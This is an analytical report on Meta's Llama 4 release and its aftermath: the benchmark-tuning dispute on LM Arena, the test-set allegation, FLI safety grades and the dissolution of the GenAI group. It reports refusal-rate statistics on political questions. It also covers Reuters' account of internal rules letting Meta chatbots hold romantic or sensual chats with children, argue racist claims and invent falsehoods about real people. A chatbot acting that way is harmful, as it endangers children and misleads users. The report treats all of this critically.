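Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025 with a blog post and a model card, a short document describing a model and its tests, but no research paper like those for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Meta reported in the post that the new models refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. This may well be an improvement, since many such questions are harmless. But the Llama 3 team had tried to balance refusals against violations, and these figures mean little without a violation rate.

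The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), which gathered evidence until late June, found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. It recommended that Meta do more risk assessment and publish the results in future model cards. Meta had described its weapons-planning study in the Llama 3 paper a year earlier, so its public reporting on safety testing seems to have become less detailed as its models improved.

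### The rules for Meta's own chatbots

The usefulness of a violation rate depends on the policy it is measured against. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the Reuters story, which Global News published in Canada as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

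The document also allowed Meta AI to write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to invent damaging claims about a living person as long as it labelled them untrue. But it barred the assistant from giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. "GenAI" in the title may refer to the technology rather than Al-Dahle's group, and Reuters did not say which team wrote the rules.

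Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He said such conversations should never have been allowed and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the new version.

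The passage seems unlikely to have been a simple mistake, given who had approved the document. US senator Edward Markey called its inclusion "inexplicable" in a letter urging Meta to keep minors off its chatbots altogether. The standards don't show how often chatbots behaved this way, or whether Meta used the same rules to test the Llama models it released. But a chatbot could have had such a conversation with a child without breaking the written rules, so compliance with a company's own policy is a limited measure of safety.

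### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies' safety practices since December 2024. Its staff collect public evidence and send the companies a survey. A panel of outside experts then grades each company from A+ to F in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Each expert decides how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages the experts' grades within each area, and averages the six results.

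Meta came last of the six companies in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), according to the scores in Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. Meta has done somewhat better since, including in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the highest score each time.

| Edition | Meta's grade | Meta's score | Meta's rank | Highest score |
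|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | F | 0.65 | 6th of 6 | 2.13 |
| July 2025 | D | 1.06 | 5th of 7 | 2.64 |
| December 2025 | D | 1.10 | 6th of 8 | 2.67 |
| July 2026 | D+ | 1.32 | 4th of 9 | 2.66 |

Only the first two editions are very informative about GenAI, since Meta had broken up the group before the later ones came out. The grades also partly measure how open companies are about their safety work. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report, and that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Some of its criteria reflect its own views. For example, one indicator in the 2026 edition is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

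Much of Meta's early improvement came from publishing its Frontier AI Framework. Meta's grade for safety frameworks rose from F in 2024 to D+ in 2025 and C- in 2026. Its grade for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was F every time. For current harms, the area closest to refusal training, Meta received a D in 2024, a D+ in both 2025 editions and a D- in 2026. The drop may be partly because the institute had added safety incidents and military use to that area.

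## What went wrong with Llama 4, and how did the group end?

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on Saturday, 5 April 2025. The group had been under pressure since January, when DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released an open-weight model that attracted enormous attention. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) cites a report in The Information, based on unnamed sources, that Meta had repeatedly postponed Llama 4 because it fell short of internal expectations. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), claimed that Maverick achieved results similar to those of DeepSeek's V3 in reasoning and coding with less than half as many active parameters.

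### A change of design

Llama 4 was the group's first mixture-of-experts model, after the dense networks of Llama 3. In Maverick, dense layers alternate with layers that contain 128 separate blocks of weights, called experts, and one shared expert. Each token goes through the shared expert and one of the 128, so the model uses only 17 billion of its 400 billion weights per token. Scout also uses 17 billion weights per token, but it has only 16 experts and 109 billion weights in total.

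This design saves arithmetic but not memory, because every expert must stay loaded in case the next token needs it. Meta said Scout would fit on a single H100 chip if each weight were rounded to four bits. At that precision, Scout takes up about 55 of the chip's 80 gigabytes. Maverick needs a whole server. Llama 3.1 8B takes about 4 gigabytes at the same precision, which many laptops can manage, but Llama 4 offered no model of similar size to people who ran earlier Llama models at home.

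Meta also announced Llama 4 Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters and nearly 2 trillion in total. Behemoth was still in training, but Meta had already used it to help train Maverick. At each step, Maverick learned from both the correct next token and the probabilities Behemoth assigned to all the possible tokens, which carry more information than the correct token alone.

The model cards confirm that the released Llama 4 models took far less computing to train than Llama 3.1 405B. The chip-hours below come from Microsoft's copies of the cards, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* and *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. The operation counts use the rule 6 × active parameters × tokens.

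| Model | H100 chip-hours | Operations | Operations compared with the 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.0 million | 4.1 × 10^24 | 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.38 million | 2.2 × 10^24 | 6% |

The difference is smaller in chip-hours, at 16% for Scout and 8% for Maverick, because each chip did less arithmetic per hour in the Llama 4 runs.

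But Meta was not economising overall, because most of the computing for Llama 4 probably went into Behemoth, a model it never released. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the Llama 4 data mixture, it needed about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, 1.4 times as many as the 405B. Training it would take 32,000 chips about seven weeks at the speed Meta reported.

On Meta's own tests, Maverick was a clear improvement on the 405B. It scored 69.8 to the 405B's 49.0 on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and 43.4 to 27.7 on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. Scout was less impressive, scoring 32.8 on LiveCodeBench, slightly below the 33.3 of Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had released four months earlier.

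### The score of 1417

The launch post also advertised a score of 1417 on LM Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which looks for the set of scores that best predicts who beat whom. The predicted chance that model A beats model B is

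P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 20 points means 53%, and a lead of 100 means 64%.

Meta had not released the model that scored 1417. The post credited the score to an "experimental chat version", and a note in Meta's materials said the company had optimised it for conversation. LM Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When the site adjusted for length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

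The downloadable version scored 1273 when LM Arena added it, and on 12 April it ranked 32nd. The rank alone makes it look worse than it was, because many scores were close together and some well-regarded Anthropic models also ranked below older systems. But it scored 144 points below the experimental version, which is a very large gap for two versions of the same model. A gap that size means the experimental version would win about 70% of votes against the released one.

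LM Arena said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it promised to change its rules. Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the site did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

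Fortune (2026) wrote that Meta had "later admitted" using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores. That is a little unfair, because the launch post had already mentioned the experimental version. But Meta used the score to promote a model that had not achieved it, and few readers would have understood this from the wording. Zuckerberg was quite open about it a few weeks later, saying in remarks quoted by Willison (2025) that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a Maverick that could reach the top, and that the released version had no such tuning.

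### Private testing on LM Arena

At the end of April the dispute widened to LM Arena itself, when Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They analysed records of about 2 million contests and found that some companies could test many unreleased models on the site without publishing the scores. Meta had tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard just before Llama 4 came out, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google, the next most active, had tested 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March, while academic laboratories had tested none.

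The researchers objected that this let companies choose their luckiest result. A model's score depends partly on its quality and partly on chance variation in who voted and what they asked. If a company tests many variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be too high, even if all the variants are equally good.

To show this, the team submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper discloses that many of the researchers, including both first authors, work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

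LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. It said any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It also rejected the paper's simulation of how much private testing could raise a score, saying the researchers had chosen the amount of variation between models arbitrarily. LMArena estimated that the benefit after 50 tests and 3,000 votes was about 11 points, and that it would shrink as new votes came in.

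LM Arena seems to be right about the simulation. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, although more variants should give a larger gain. The margins of error in the paper's own experiment suggest a smaller effect, since they were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 10. The best of 27 identical models would then score about two standard deviations too high on average, or 20 points. Luck of that size could move a model several places, but it cannot explain a gap of 144 points. Most of the gap must have come from real differences in how the experimental Maverick answered.

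Private testing can also help with that kind of tuning, because companies see what visitors ask and which answers they like. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LM Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LM Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. This is a reasonable caveat, and the experiment does not show that Meta trained Llama 4 on such data.

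LM Arena's organisers defended private testing by saying that it helps companies find their best model, which is good for everyone. That defence holds only if the company releases the model it tested. LM Arena said it had always published results only for publicly available models, yet it had listed the experimental Maverick with a score of 1417. Willison complained that the site's first reply had not addressed the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best. LM Arena later promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 new votes.

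### The allegation about test sets

A more serious accusation came from an anonymous post on a Chinese website, supposedly by a Meta employee who had resigned over the matter. According to the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the writer claimed that Llama 4 remained well behind the best open models. The writer also claimed that company leaders then suggested mixing test questions into post-training to make the results look "okay", with a deadline at the end of April. A model trained this way can score well by remembering answers, so its scores no longer measure ability.

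Al-Dahle wrote that the claim was "simply not true" and that Meta "would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to the services running the model. He said Meta had released it as soon as it was ready, and those services would need several days to get their software working properly.

Some evidence suggests that early results were unreliable. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, first gave Scout 36 points on its general index, then raised the score to 43 after it began accepting answers phrased as "The best answer is A". Maverick's score rose only from 49 to 50. These changes corrected a fault in the scoring, not in the software running the model, so they do not confirm Al-Dahle's explanation. Poor software also cannot account for the LM Arena gap, since Meta had deliberately tuned a different model.

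Artificial Analysis found no marked weakness in reasoning, coding or mathematics, and placed Maverick close to GPT-4o and a few points behind DeepSeek's latest V3. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which combines results from many tests into one index, ranks Maverick 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time of release. These results suggest that Maverick was a decent model but not among the best, and make it unlikely that Meta simply invented its scores.

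They do not settle the allegation, though, and it remains unproven. A model that has memorised the answers to a public test will score highly no matter who runs it. New questions are a better check, and Meta's LiveCodeBench result used problems published after the model's pre-training data ended in August 2024. But the anonymous writer was describing post-training, which came later and could have included newer material. According to the OSAI Index, which tracks the openness of AI models, Meta also published no description of its data that would help outsiders check.

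Yann LeCun, the founder of FAIR, added to the suspicion in January 2026 when he told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This suggests the problem went beyond LM Arena, but he accused the team of choosing a convenient version for each test, not of training on the questions. LeCun has also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first LLaMA, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him.

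### Long documents

Meta's claims about context length held up badly. Meta said Scout could handle 10 million tokens, but had trained it on texts of at most 256,000 and relied on architectural changes to make it work on texts 40 times longer. As evidence, Meta cited tests of how well the model predicted tokens in very long pieces of code, and others in which it found a fact hidden in a long text, which is much easier than following a whole document.

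Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tested the harder skill of understanding a long story. Its questions require a model to follow changes over the course of the story and to separate what a character knows from what the reader knows. With 120,000 tokens of text, about 1% of the length Meta advertised for Scout, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% correctly, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Maverick did no better than Llama 3.3 70B. Fiction.live ran the test within days of the launch, so faulty software may have lowered the scores somewhat, but the gap to Gemini is very large.

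One of Meta's own tests also gives little reason for confidence. The models had to translate between English and Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with few speakers, using a book about the language. When translating into Kalamang, Maverick scored 54.0 with half the book and 50.8 with all of it, while Scout's score fell from 42.2 to 39.7. Scores for translating into English hardly changed, so the second half of the book helped neither model.

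### Why did Llama 4 disappoint?

Technical choices probably explain a good deal of what went wrong. In one release, the group changed the architecture, trained on text and images together from the start, greatly lengthened the context and rebuilt its post-training. Any of these changes could cause problems, and making them together would have made the source hard to find. Llama 4 also launched without a reasoning model, the type that works through a problem at length before answering. By April 2025, reasoning models were ahead on mathematics and science. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that an early Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on several tests but trailed two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

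The evidence for a damaging deadline is weaker. The anonymous post mentions one, and the weekend launch and early software problems suggest some haste. But according to The Information, Meta repeatedly delayed the release. The two accounts could both be true if Meta ran out of patience after several delays, though both rely on anonymous sources.

Departures from the group are well documented, but they don't explain why the problems came with Llama 4. Most of the people who wrote the first LLaMA paper had left well before the group built Llama 3.1. Later departures may have mattered more.

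LeCun blames the product teams, which he says ignored promising research and chose what was "safe and proven". FAIR and GenAI were divided, and LeCun was in a position to see it. But Llama 4's new architecture and 10-million-token context were not cautious choices. LeCun also thinks large language models are a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, so some of the ideas he wanted Meta to adopt might not have produced a better Llama.

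### The break-up

In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, again citing unnamed sources, that Meta had delayed Behemoth until the autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4*, a page on a personal website, that Meta eventually abandoned the model because it performed poorly. Meta's own *Llama 4* page still offered only Scout and Maverick in August 2026.

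Later in May, Cox split the group into an AI products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, which took over the Llama models. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Al-Dahle co-led AGI Foundations with Amir Frenkel and was no longer in charge of products.

In June Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang in charge of all the company's AI teams, including FAIR. On 19 August Meta dissolved AGI Foundations, which had lasted less than three months, and divided Superintelligence Labs into four parts. One of them, TBD Lab, was to build the most advanced models under Wang. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division but spared TBD Lab.

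LeCun told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg had been "really upset" about the Llama 4 results, had lost confidence in everyone involved and had "sidelined the entire GenAI organization". The order of events fits this account, although Meta also wanted to catch up with its competitors and might have recruited new leaders anyway. LeCun himself now reported to Wang, whom he called "young" and "inexperienced" in the same interview (Small, 2026). News of LeCun's plan to leave came out in November 2025 (Smith, 2025), and he went on to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which builds models that learn from video and other data about the physical world. Al-Dahle also left and became chief technology officer of Airbnb in January 2026.
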